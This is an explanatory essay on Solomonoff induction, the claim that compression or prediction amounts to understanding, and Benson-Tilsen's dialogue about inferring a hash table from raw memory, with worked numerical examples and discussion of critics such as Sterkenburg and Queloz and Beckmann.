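# Solomonoff induction and whether data that predict a phenomenon suffice for understanding it

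## Solomonoff induction and what it means for data to pin a phenomenon down

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction. It runs every possible computer program, keeps the ones that reproduce the data so far, and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving more weight to shorter programs. If someone has gathered enough data about a phenomenon for this method to predict it correctly from then on, do they also have enough to understand how it works?

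Ray Solomonoff published his method in 1964 to address the old problem of how much a record of the past should change what one expects of the future. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability for each hypothesis, and each observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of the rest. This solves only part of the problem, because it leaves open how to set the starting probabilities. Solomonoff proposed a way to set them for every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that he solved the problem of inductive inference, while Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, thinks that he did not. They agree about nearly all of the mathematics, which this section covers first.

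### The weighted vote

We assume the data are a string of 0s and 1s, which excludes little, since any digital record has that form. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer, given suitable instructions. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. We choose one such machine and use it throughout. A program is a string of bits fed to this machine, and it reproduces the data if its output begins with exactly those data. Anything it prints after that is its prediction.

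The universal prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each bit, would spell out the program. For the weights to behave like probabilities, no complete program may be the beginning of another. Otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1, as a character points out in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021). For example, the programs "0", "1" and "01" would have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25.

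Now write M(x) for the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string x. Prediction is a ratio of two such totals:

probability that the next bit is 0 = M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Here x0 is the data with a 0 added at the end, and x1 is the data with a 1 added. Learning needs no further rule, because a program that has printed a wrong bit is no longer counted in either total, and the remaining programs keep their original weights.

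Solomonoff induction can represent chance even though it counts only programs with fixed outputs. For example, a short program that copies out whatever bits follow it can be combined with every possible record of n coin tosses. The resulting programs all have the same weight, and half of them continue with a 0, so together they give each outcome of the next toss a probability of one half. One can also build the method from hypotheses that output probabilities directly, and the two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

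### Three programs and six bits

Suppose, for simplicity, that the data are 010101 and that only three programs on the chosen machine reproduce them. A real universal machine would have infinitely many. Program A is 5 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1 forever, say by flipping a stored bit at each step. Program A' is 7 bits long and prints the same endless output by counting its steps from zero and printing 0 on even steps and 1 on odd ones. Program B is 9 bits long and prints 010101, then ones forever.

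| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit | Share after 010101 | Share after 0101010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 | 16/21 | 4/5 |
| A' | 7 bits | 4/512 | 0 | 4/21 | 1/5 |
| B | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | 1/21 | 0 |

The next bit is therefore 0 with probability 20/21, or about 95%. If it is 0, that eliminates B. A and A' remain, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1, and that ratio will never change because they predict the same bits. The data then determine what comes next, but not whether the thing producing them contains a switch or a counter.

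Here, data pin a phenomenon down when nearly all the remaining weight lies on programs that make the same predictions about what comes next. There can be many such programs, and they can work very differently inside. Rathmanner and Hutter don't see this as a problem. They hold that only the predictions matter for making decisions, and that models are something people happen to find satisfying.

The definition says "nearly" because, on a full universal machine, some weight always remains on programs that follow the pattern up to some point and then break it. Programs that break it at a round number get more of this weight, since a round number takes fewer bits to write into a program. After a run of ones, the method therefore gives a 0 slightly more probability at step 1,000,000 than at step 982,093. Data can also pin down the wrong prediction. If B was the source all along, then after 010101,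 20/21 of the weight was on programs that were about to make a wrong prediction.

### The convergence theorem

If a source prints one fixed sequence, and the shortest program for that sequence has K bits, the method's total error is limited. That program is never eliminated, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−K). This total is also at most the product of the probabilities the method gave to the bits that appeared. An infinite product of numbers no greater than 1 can stay above a fixed positive floor only if nearly all of them are close to 1. The amounts by which these probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at most K ln 2 over the whole infinite sequence, or about 693 for a program of 1,000 bits.

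Solomonoff proved a more general version in 1978, for sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true source and K(μ) its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the gap between the method's probability for a 0 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of these squared errors, over all time, is at most

(ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

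up to a constant that does not depend on the data. (Rathmanner and Hutter print the bound as K(μ) ln 2, because they add up the errors on every possible next symbol. With two symbols, counting one of them halves the bound.) A source of 1,000 bits gives about 347. To get a feel for that number: leaving the constant aside, the method can expect to be off by 0.5 or more on at most some 1,390 occasions, and by 0.1 or more on at most some 35,000. In a stream of a billion bits those are very few.

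Even when the total error is finite, some of the errors can come late. A source may follow a simple pattern for a long time and then switch to an intricate one, and the bound already allows for the errors after the switch. A second bound is more useful for judging whether data pin a phenomenon down. It covers only the errors still to come after n observations, and its main term is the complexity of the source given those observations. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a stream that repeats a single picture of about a million bits. The bound starts on the order of a million and is tiny once the picture has appeared in full, because a very short program can then copy the picture from the earlier data.

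The theorem assumes that some computer program could calculate the source's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still a restriction, and that it rests on a claim about nature that is hard to evaluate. Sterkenburg also argues that a method with a built-in assumption about the world isn't universal in the sense its advocates want. The assumption can stand for the present question, because someone who asks whether prediction suffices for understanding has already granted that the prediction succeeds.

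### Why predicting well and describing briefly are the same achievement

To compress data, one gives short codewords to likely strings and long ones to unlikely strings. The best codeword length for a string of probability P is −log2 P bits, up to rounding, so a string of probability 1/2 gets 1 bit and a string of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. Conversely, any code can be read as a prediction that gives each string the probability 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its codeword. A scheme that assigns high probability to the data that occur therefore also describes those data briefly.

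If a predictor's loss on each bit is −log2 of the probability it gave that bit after seeing the earlier ones, its losses add up to −log2 of the probability it gave the whole string. The total is therefore the same whether it predicts the string bit by bit or all at once.

In the three-program example, the total log loss never exceeds the length of the program that generates the data. The string 010101 has a total weight of 21/512, which gives a log loss of 4.61 bits. If 1s follow, the first has a probability of 1/21 and adds 4.39 bits. The total is then exactly 9 bits, the length of B, and never rises again. If the alternation continues forever instead, the total levels off at 4.68 bits, slightly less than the 5 bits of A, because A' contributes weight to the same output.

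The equivalence also yields a guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. If a rival predictor has a weight of 2^(−k) in the mixture, then on any data the mixture's total log loss is at most k bits more than the rival's. Yudkowsky applies this to a newborn child. If the instructions for wiring an infant's brain amount to a 75-megabyte program, the child can start out far ahead of Solomonoff induction, but its total advantage in log loss can never exceed 75 megabytes. The same argument applies to a program that simulates the mathematician Terence Tao looking at the data, since the list of all programs includes that one too.

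The vote may succeed because of programs that nobody could ever read, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to learn something from the winning programs. The equivalence also concerns only the total length of the description, not whether it divides into a part that states the regularities and a part that records the rest, as a two-part description does.

### The choice of machine

The weights depend on which universal machine we choose at the start. If we keep the same three programs and the same six bits of data, but switch to a machine on which B takes 3 bits, A takes 10 and A' takes 12, the probability that the next bit is 0 becomes 5/517, or about 1%.

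Defenders answer that the difference between machines disappears with enough data. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching between two given machines lengthens programs by at most a fixed number of bits. In the example, a single further 0 removes B, after which the two machines agree. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short strings, and they recommend putting all prior scientific knowledge before the data so that the string is never short.

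Yudkowsky calculates how long a biased choice of machine can favor a bad hypothesis. A machine could give a 1-bit code to the hypothesis "the next bit is 1 with probability 99%, whatever has happened" and a 200-bit code to Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from the counts so far. If about half the data are ones, each 1 roughly doubles the 99% hypothesis's odds against Laplace's rule and each 0 divides them by about 50, so the hypothesis loses more than 2 bits per observation on average. Its head start is gone after about 100 observations. If a machine needed two billion bits to encode even a fair coin, the head start would last a billion observations, which is less than a year at 60 a second.

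This is a good answer to a crank, who would have to show everyone his absurd machine, but it helps less someone with a fixed body of data. The program that translates between two machines has a finite length, but that length has no upper limit across all machines. For any finite record and any conclusion, there is some machine on which the record supports that conclusion. Data therefore pin a phenomenon down only relative to a machine chosen beforehand.

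Rathmanner and Hutter make the convergence between these predictors sound slightly more general than it is. The guarantee holds with probability 1 when a computable source generates the data, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

His deeper objection concerns simplicity. The proofs above require only that every candidate source has a positive starting weight. A mixture with any other positive weights over the same sources would also converge, with a different constant in the bound. So the proof relies on the mixture covering a wide range of sources, and the theorem doesn't show that shorter programs are more likely to be right.

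Rathmanner and Hutter think the same mathematics fundamentally justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. They treat all programs of some great length as equally likely, and observe that a short program appears many times among them, once for every way of padding it out. But as Sterkenburg replies, this starting point is optional, because inputs that are not fair coin tosses can give exactly the same family of predictors, and then the simple link between a program's weight and its length disappears. Yudkowsky argues more modestly, and correctly, that anyone who spreads a finite amount of probability over infinitely many programs must eventually give the complicated ones very little. But as his own sceptical character notices, this argument works for any way of measuring complexity, not just program length.

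The 4-to-1 lead of A over A' reflects how the chosen machine happens to encode the two programs, so the theorem gives no reason to count it as evidence for A.

### Nobody can run it

To calculate M(x), one has to know which programs will ever print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. One can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each when it prints x. The estimate of M(x) then rises towards the true value, but one never knows how far below it the estimate still is. Predictions are even harder to approximate, because they are ratios of such totals and the next estimate of a ratio may be further from the truth than the last. No general procedure can therefore certify that a body of data pins something down, because a short program with a large weight may still print the data later.

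The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. In the modern form of his argument, we can build a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. At each step, we calculate the probabilities that the predictor assigns to 0 and to 1, and write down a bit to which it assigns no more than 1/2. A computer can carry this out, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

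The usual defence is that an ideal can be useful even if it is unattainable. Solomonoff called his method a gold standard, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect play in chess, which is easy to define but which nobody can compute. Yudkowsky also uses chess as an example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay of the 1830s that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power would play it perfectly. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon already understood what the task was. A reader called gjm, commenting on the dialogue, objected that the analogy is too favourable to Solomonoff induction, because the full tree of chess games is enormous but finite, whereas no finite amount of computing gives M(x).

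Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limit on running time. Requiring a predictor to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out no computable predictor. Every approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, the ability to learn every computable pattern.

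He also relays a dilemma for defenders who combine two replies. They answer the charge that the machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictions converge, and the charge that nobody can run the method by saying that computers can approximate it. But Putnam's construction defeats each computable approximation on some sequence, and two approximations may fail on different sequences. Nothing then guarantees that they will converge on the same predictions, even when the source is computable. A defender could answer that the approximation only estimates the ideal probabilities, which do converge. That answer defends the definition, but it is little help to anyone who has to predict with the estimates.

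Solomonoff induction, as an ideal, gives a clear meaning to "the data suffice for prediction", which we need before we can ask whether the data also suffice for understanding. It does not give a method that anyone could follow, or an independent reason to trust the shortest program.

### One stream, and not one phenomenon

The examples so far used data selected in advance, but the full theory uses everything the predictor has observed. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic asks for the probability that Canada will invade the United States, and imagines the data as a row of years marked 0 for peace and 1 for war. The enthusiast insists instead that the data include everything the sceptic's senses have ever delivered, even the repeated blue of the sky, because there might have been a Canadian warplane in it that nobody noticed. For a robot with an ordinary video camera, this comes to about 66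 million bits per frame and 4 billion bits per second. The question about Canada then becomes how probable it is that future frames will show a certain headline.

A hypothesis, then, is a program for the whole stream, and it has to include the observer's place in the world. Describing that place can take more bits than describing the world. A program that prints every possible book is very short, but printing only one of them requires specifying which. If the digits of pi contain *Hamlet* somewhere, the number giving its position is about as long as the play. Similarly, the laws of physics may fit into a few kilobytes, and most of the hypothesis's length would be needed to locate the camera in the resulting universe.

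To cover a single phenomenon, the definition of pinning down has to apply to part of the data stream. Data pin down the tides at a harbour when nearly all the remaining weight lies on programs that predict the same water heights there, even if their predictions about the gulls differ. Each program may encode the Moon's orbit, the shape of the sea bed and the observer's position on the quay in one undivided string of bits. Their weighted prediction is the same whether or not anyone can tell which bits concern the tide.

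## The view that to predict well enough is to understand

Some computer scientists hold that whatever predicts a phenomenon well enough also understands it, even if nobody can read the programs that make the predictions. The strong version of this view is that prediction and understanding are the same thing. The weaker version is that they differ, but a good enough predictor always acquires understanding as well. Defenders of the view often shift between the two, and some objections refute only the strong version.

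### Comprehension as compression

The best-known slogan for this view, "comprehension is compression", comes from Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped found the theory of program length in the 1960s. Chaitin (2002) defended it in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, where by compression he meant explaining many facts with few assumptions. He gave the argument again in a lecture, *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005). Leibniz noticed in 1686 that some equation runs through any finite set of points, however randomly scattered. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded from this in 1932 that the idea of a law is empty if a law may be as complicated as we like.

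Chaitin writes, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He treats a theory as a program that calculates the facts. Any set of facts can be calculated by a program that prints them verbatim, but that program is as long as the facts and explains nothing. A theory therefore succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts.

Understanding then comes in degrees, measured in bits. Nobody can be sure they have reached the highest degree, since proving that an N-bit program is the shortest for its output requires a theory of about N bits. Chaitin also disregards running time, so he considers a short theory good even if its predictions take a long time to calculate.

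Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, give the example of the numbers 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24, which look irregular until one sees that they are the odd primes plus one. Anyone who has seen this can write the list more briefly and predict that 30 comes next. They call compression a reliable proof of understanding, which is a weaker claim than that compression is understanding.

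The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also links prediction to compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) quotes him as saying that whatever you can predict, you don't have to store. But he is more interested in how much an observer's predictions improve than in how good they are. According to Maguire and colleagues' summary, he holds that data become interesting to an observer who is learning to predict them better, and that curiosity is a drive to make such progress. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store a tune, but only 400 after noticing how its theme repeats. On this view, she enjoys the saving of 600 bits. She can make no such progress with random noise or with a tune she already knows by heart.

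According to Queloz and Beckmann, Daniel Wilkenfeld was the first to bring the information-theoretic notion of compression into the philosophy of understanding, in 2018. They summarise his view as saying that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that together generate useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description. This is more careful than the slogan, since someone who has memorised Newton's equations but can't work with them has the representation without the process. The information also only has to be useful, so a person can ignore detail that serves no purpose, whereas Chaitin's programs have to reproduce every bit.

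### A prize for shrinking Wikipedia

Marcus Hutter, who defends Solomonoff induction, said in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't "see any difference between compression, understanding and prediction". He was talking about data that scientists already have. He considers designing experiments to get more data part of decision making.

In 2006 Hutter started a cash prize based on this idea. Entrants now compete to produce the smallest file from which a computer can rebuild one gigabyte of Wikipedia exactly, as described in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Hutter reasons that the ultimate compressor of an encyclopedia should "understand" all human knowledge. The decompressor counts towards the size, because otherwise an entrant could submit an empty archive and a gigabyte-long program that prints the whole text. Such a program would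 be the kind of theory that Chaitin said explains nothing.

Hutter links compression to understanding in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's answers to common questions. He takes a passage about the markup languages HTML and XML and blanks out twelve words. A reader who knows no English can only guess that the gaps repeat nearby words. An English speaker can fill in "represented" and "two", and someone who knows markup languages can also fill in "attribute values". The compressed file doesn't need to store words that a reader can fill in. Hutter concludes that if a program can restore text as well as a human can, we should credit it with the same understanding.

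The results so far give some reason to doubt that conclusion. The record of September 2024 is 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. Hutter cites Claude Shannon's estimates that human text contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, so the record is already within that range. The comparison is loose because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup. Still, the program must run on a single processor core with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and it would be strange to say that it understands the encyclopedia as a person does.

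A defender can answer that the easy savings come from spelling, grammar and markup, and that only the last savings require understanding. That is plausible, but the whole view then depends on what counts as predicting "well enough". We can't learn much about those last savings from the contest. The essayist Gwern calls the contest impeccable in theory, but objects that its small fixed file and tight limits test compression under the wrong conditions.

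### The argument in four steps

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever applies the idea to language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Queloz and Beckmann quote him as saying that text is a "projection of the world" and that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". His example is a detective story that stops just before the detective names the culprit. Predicting the name requires working out who lied and who had a motive.

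We can spell out the reasoning behind this in four steps:

1. *A regularity that affects what we observe will show up in enough data.* Suppose that under some condition an event happens 60% of the time, and that a predictor which ignores the condition says 50%. It loses about 0.029 bits per observation on average. If describing the regularity adds 100 bits to a program, the longer program has earned them back after about 3,400 observations.
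2. *A predictor close to the optimum must exploit the regularity.* The loss from ignoring it grows forever, whereas Solomonoff induction never falls behind a given rival by more than a fixed number of bits. A predictor that keeps up with it must therefore end up saying something close to 60%.
3. *Any question with an observable answer can take the form of a continuation.* "What happens if I open this valve?" becomes a report of the experiment that stops before the result. A request for an explanation becomes a record of a lesson that stops before the teacher's reply.
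4. *Nothing remains that could make a difference.* Suppose someone insists that a perfect predictor still fails to understand. If some exam would reveal the failure, the exam consists of questions with observable answers, and the predictor passes it. If no exam would reveal it, the missing understanding makes no difference to anything anyone could observe.

The argument is strong for an ideal predictor with unlimited data but much weaker for an actual predictor with a good average score. If the detective story has eight equally likely suspects, a predictor with no idea who did it loses 3 bits when predicting the murderer's name. If the novel has 500,000 characters at one bit each, those 3 bits are less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. So a predictor can come extremely close to the best possible score and never solve a murder. Over a million such novels, it would lose three million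 bits this way, which is why the best possible score requires solving the murders. But a low average loss alone doesn't show whether a predictor predicts that well, or on which subjects.

Some philosophers also reject the last step because, they argue, an explanation makes claims about what exists and a program doesn't. Even without that objection, passing every exam shows only that the predictor gives the right answers. The argument for the strong claim depends on the further assumption that understanding is nothing more than giving right answers. Someone who thinks that understanding causes the right answers has no reason to accept that assumption.

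### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, which appears on Read the Sequences, suggests that understanding a phenomenon takes far less data than most people expect. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record each change as a bit, depending on whether the star got brighter or dimmer. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the changes stop.

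The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that grows from simple rules applied to neighbouring cells. To test such theories, researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' own models predict the other 224. They think complicated models fitted to the whole grid are probably worthless.

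Ten years later a second grid arrives. It is consistent with the supposed objects having moved slightly, and it looks nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata. After the third grid, the physicists have to make major changes to their theory of motion, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, people work out that they live in a simulation, learn the psychology of the beings who run it, and escape. By then, three days have passed for those beings since they began teaching humans their language.

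Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In theory, each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 40,000 fully informative bits could single out laws of physics that take five kilobytes to write down. The first grid has about a hundred times as many bits, although much of it is redundant. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

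This last claim confuses considering a theory with establishing it. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory of gravity before it sees any frames, so considering a theory takes no data. Identifying the right one takes a great deal. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that a few frames are far from enough. From several frames one could infer objects, three dimensions and constant acceleration. But two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other, which counts, if anything, against the idea that masses attract. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. The same frames could also come from a camera on an accelerating spaceship or from an animation, as titotal's own picture of an apple does.

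The story's moral goes further than its plot. After the first grid, two theories remain, and it takes a second grid to decide between them. The story supports the view that data can contain enough information about a hidden world long before ordinary people would notice. It gives less support to the strong claim, because its physicists use prediction to test whether they have understood the other world, and they are looking for a set of equations for the objects in it.

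### The stenographer

Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws of motion. Queloz and Beckmann compare him with an ingenious stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. She also makes them much shorter, but she learns nothing about the planets by doing so.

An invented example illustrates how serious the problem is. Each of 10,000 entries takes 100 bits, of which 60 spell out words such as the planet's name and 40 give its position. Shorthand reduces the words to 5 bits. Kepler's laws reduce the position to 8 bits, which record how far the planet was from its predicted position.

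| Description | Key or laws | Each entry | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahe's tables | none | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Shorthand | 1,000 bits | 45 bits | 451,000 bits |
| Kepler's laws | 2,000 bits | 68 bits | 682,000 bits |
| Both | 3,000 bits | 13 bits | 133,000 bits |

If the only test were whose book is shortest, the stenographer would rank above Kepler. She is also a problem for Wilkenfeld's formula, at least as summarized above, because her book and her skill in reading it generate useful information about the planets from a shorter description than Brahe's.

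Ordinary file compression raises the same doubt. A program that makes .zip files looks for repeated strings and for symbols that occur more often than others, and nobody thinks it understands the documents. Queloz and Beckmann reply that such a program does capture regularities, though shallow ones. They report that Delétang and colleagues turned a standard compressor into a crude predictor and used it to generate new data, which came out noisy. The stenographer also captures regularities, but they are regularities of the notation. They would help her with other texts in the same notation, but not with predicting where Venus will be next month.

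This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. If the same data can be shortened by using quite different regularities, the amount of compression doesn't show what the compressor has understood. The slogan has to become something like "comprehension of a subject is compression by means of the regularities of that subject", and we can't use file size to check whether a compressor meets that condition, so we have to test it on Venus. It also isn't always obvious what counts as mere notation. Queloz and Beckmann mention that one can define all the usual connectives of logic from one connective, "not both". Using only that connective makes everyday reasoning longer and harder to follow, but for someone studying logic, the fact that it can be done is a real discovery.

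The stenographer example does not refute the weaker claim. The shortest book in the table uses both kinds of regularity, so anyone who gets near the optimum needs Kepler's laws, or something equivalent, as well as the shorthand. Whether trained predictors find such laws is an empirical question.

An example from Hutter himself raises a further problem for the strong claim. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he recalls programming the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a very short program can draw. He came back to it every couple of years to try to understand it. By solving high-order polynomials, he worked out where the centres of its circles lie and roughly how large they are, and he slowly got a feeling for why it has the shape it does. His first program had already compressed the picture enormously and predicted every point it drew, so if compression, prediction and understanding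 were the same, he would have had nothing left to find out.

The polynomials locate the circles without drawing the whole picture, but this makes them a better predictor only if speed counts. Chaitin deliberately leaves speed out, and it does not affect the universal prior. The weaker claim can accommodate the case if we make the task harder, because a predictor that had to locate the circles without time to draw the picture first would need something like Hutter's polynomials.

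## The view that the kind of data matters: a hash table seen through computer memory

Hutter had the formula for the Mandelbrot set and could draw it perfectly for years before he saw why it has its shape. An investigator who has only a record of what something does, and none of the concepts that would explain it, is much worse off. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, published a dialogue about such an investigator.

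An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. Inside it, arrays of capacitors gain and lose charge in complicated patterns. The explorer can tell that the arrays are the computer's memory (RAM), but not what the patterns mean. How could anyone work out what program it is running?

Two characters discuss the problem. Red defends Benson-Tilsen's view, and Blue questions it. To make the problem concrete, Red imagines a friend, Green, watching the memory of a computer that uses a hash table, a common way of storing data. Green has never heard of hash tables or anything much like them. Red and Blue look for advice that would help Green understand faster, but they may not simply explain hash tables, because nobody could do the same for the explorer.

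Red answers that Green should spend most of the time on something other than the memory. Red's first moral is that data can be the wrong data to learn from even when they depend closely on a phenomenon and are "enough to pin it down in the eyes of Solomonoff induction".

### What a hash table looks like from outside

Suppose a program has to store some numbers, called keys, in eight slots of memory. It could store them in the order they arrive, but to find one again it would have to search the whole list. A hash table instead calculates the slot from the key:

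slot = ((a × key + b) mod 11) mod 8

"Mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11, and a and b are numbers the program picks when it starts. If another key already occupies the slot (a collision), the new key goes into the next free slot.

Let a = 1 and b = 1, and suppose the program stores the keys 12, 21 and 7 in that order. For 12, the sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 12 goes into slot 2. For 21, the sum is 22, which leaves 0, so 21 goes into slot 0. For 7, the sum is 8, which leaves 8 after division by 11 and then 0 after division by 8. Slot 0 is full, so 7 goes into slot 1. To find 7 later, the program repeats the calculation, finds 21 in slot 0, and checks the next slot. This saves almost no searching with three keys, but with millions of keys and enough free space, the program still has to check only a few slots.

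The next time it starts, the program may pick a = 3. The same three keys then go into slots 4, 1 and 0.

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 21 | 7 | 12 | | | | | |
| a = 3, b = 1 | 7 | 21 | | | 12 | | | |

The keys and the idea are the same in both rows, but no key is in the same slot. The order of arrival matters too. If 7 had arrived before 21 in the first case, each would be in the other's slot.

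Red points out that real computers vary in all these ways and more. They put the table in a different region of memory each time, and some programming languages, such as Python, can change the hashing rule from one run to the next. Green sees bits rather than numbered slots with keys in them, so 21 might appear as 00010101 somewhere among millions of other bits.

### Three claims about the data

It is easy to confuse three claims about Green's situation:

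1. The data suffice in principle. An ideal method with no limits on time or memory could predict the computer's behaviour from them.
2. The data suffice in practice. A limited investigator, with bounded time and a limited stock of concepts, could learn from them how the computer works.
3. Anyone who has a successful predictor of the data understands the computer.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the data suffice in principle, and in this example a single snapshot is enough to work out a and b for someone who knows the form of the rule and the order in which the keys arrived. If a can be any whole number from 1 to 10 and b any whole number from 0 to 10, there are 110 possible settings. Only one of them produces the first row of the table, and only one produces the second. From the first row, the same person could also predict that the key 5 would go into slot 6.

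Solomonoff induction isn't given the rule at the start, but it will come to favour programs that contain it or something equivalent. Suppose the observed program stores five keys each time it runs. Someone who treats every arrangement as equally likely needs about 12.7 bits per run to record where the keys went. Someone who uses the hashing rule needs only 6.8 bits, enough to specify a and b. If writing the rule into a program takes 200 bits, the rule will have saved more bits than that after 34 runs.

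Blue says that ordinary science should work on brains as it does on anything else, by testing hypotheses and keeping the ones that predict better. Red also concedes that this would work in the very long run. In the comments below the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen says that by a good approach he means, roughly, one of the best for solving the problem within 30 years, and he allows that a different approach might be among the best for solving it within 300. So his case against studying the memory is mainly that it takes too long.

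### Why the search takes so long

Blue suggests looking for correlations in the memory, explaining part of the data first, or simulating various algorithms and comparing their output with the memory. Red thinks these suggestions share a weakness, because under each of them Green would keep a new idea only if it soon improved the predictions of the memory.

Suppose Green happens to think of the whole hashing rule but guesses a = 3 when the computer is using a = 1. Green predicts slots 4, 1 and 0 for the three keys, and every prediction is wrong. If Green judges ideas by whether they quickly improve predictions, Green should drop the rule. Green keeps the observation that slots 3 to 7 are empty because it improves the predictions at once. But that observation doesn't explain how the table works, and it stops being true when the program restarts with a = 3.

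A new concept often has several parts that are useless separately. Green has to realise that the key determines the position, find the arithmetic that turns one into the other, and allow for collisions. If each part has to be useful immediately, Green may never put them together. Red says that this requirement narrows the search but makes Green slower to reach the better ideas.

A poor stock of concepts can greatly slow down someone who tries ideas in order of length. Suppose a hash table takes 60 bits to describe using the concepts Green has now. Green may have to try about a billion billion shorter descriptions first. If learning some new concepts cuts the description to 10 bits, there are only about a thousand to try. Red compares this to generating random programs in Python before and after importing a library of useful functions. In theory, an ideal method can eventually ignore the extra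 bits that a poor choice of universal machine adds, but Red says that such differences matter in practice.

This is a good argument against giving up on a rule too early, but a weaker one against studying the data. A patient investigator would try all 110 settings before rejecting the rule, much as scientists adjust a model's free parameters before deciding whether it fits. Real hash tables can have far too many settings to try, but then the difficulty depends on the particular system, and the argument doesn't establish how common such systems are.

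Red gives several other cases in which accurate prediction is a poor way to gain understanding. Predicting soccer precisely enough would eventually require you to learn quantum mechanics, but nobody would recommend studying quantum mechanics through soccer. You could also simulate the physics of a calculator precisely enough to predict what would happen if someone pressed any button or tampered with any wire. You would need to know some addition to write the simulator, but you might never notice that addition explains why the calculator is built as it is.

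The orbit of Mercury is a harder case, because data that are poor material for inventing a theory can still be very good for testing it. General relativity explains a part of the orbit that Newton's theory gets wrong, which helped to convince people that general relativity was right. Red argues that studying the orbit would still have been a poor way to arrive at the theory. A commenter agrees, and suggests that Einstein learned much more from noticing how closely uniform gravity resembles uniform acceleration. The orbit would have been little use to him in 1907, but it probably helped a few years later, when he was working out the consequences of an early version of the theory.

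Red thinks experiments can help people find concepts. Michael Faraday spent years working with magnets and electric currents, and could trace the lines of force in one arrangement after another. Red thinks Faraday's data were close to the phenomenon itself, whereas the contents of RAM give a garbled and partial picture of a hash table.

One commenter thinks Benson-Tilsen's problem may be as hard as a scientific problem can be, since hash functions are meant to be hard to reverse. Benson-Tilsen replies that someone who knew what to look for could still recognize the hash table from the pattern of collisions and from the moments when a full table moves to a larger space in memory. He adds that the story would work just as well with a program that scrambles nothing.

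The ban on experiments matters more. Suppose Green could choose keys and store them one at a time in an empty table. With a = 1, keys 1 to 6 would go into slots 2 to 7, and key 7 would go into slot 0. Green would probably suspect some arithmetic. With a = 3, keys 1 to 5 would go into slots 4, 7, 2, 3 and 5, with key 4 going into slot 3 because slot 2 was already full. That pattern is less obvious, but still a good start. Red admits that keeping Green away from the keyboard and screen is artificial. Neuroscientists have tried their field's methods on a real microprocessor, where they could experiment as well as observe.

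### Learning about the computer by working on something else

Red then tells Blue, as a hint, that nobody will ever decode the alien computer, but that by the year 3000 humans will have a name for the algorithm inside it, J-trees. Blue at first finds the hint absurd and proposes waiting for someone else to make the discovery. But if nobody learned about J-trees from the alien computer, people must have come across them some other way, presumably by finding them useful in work with their own computers.

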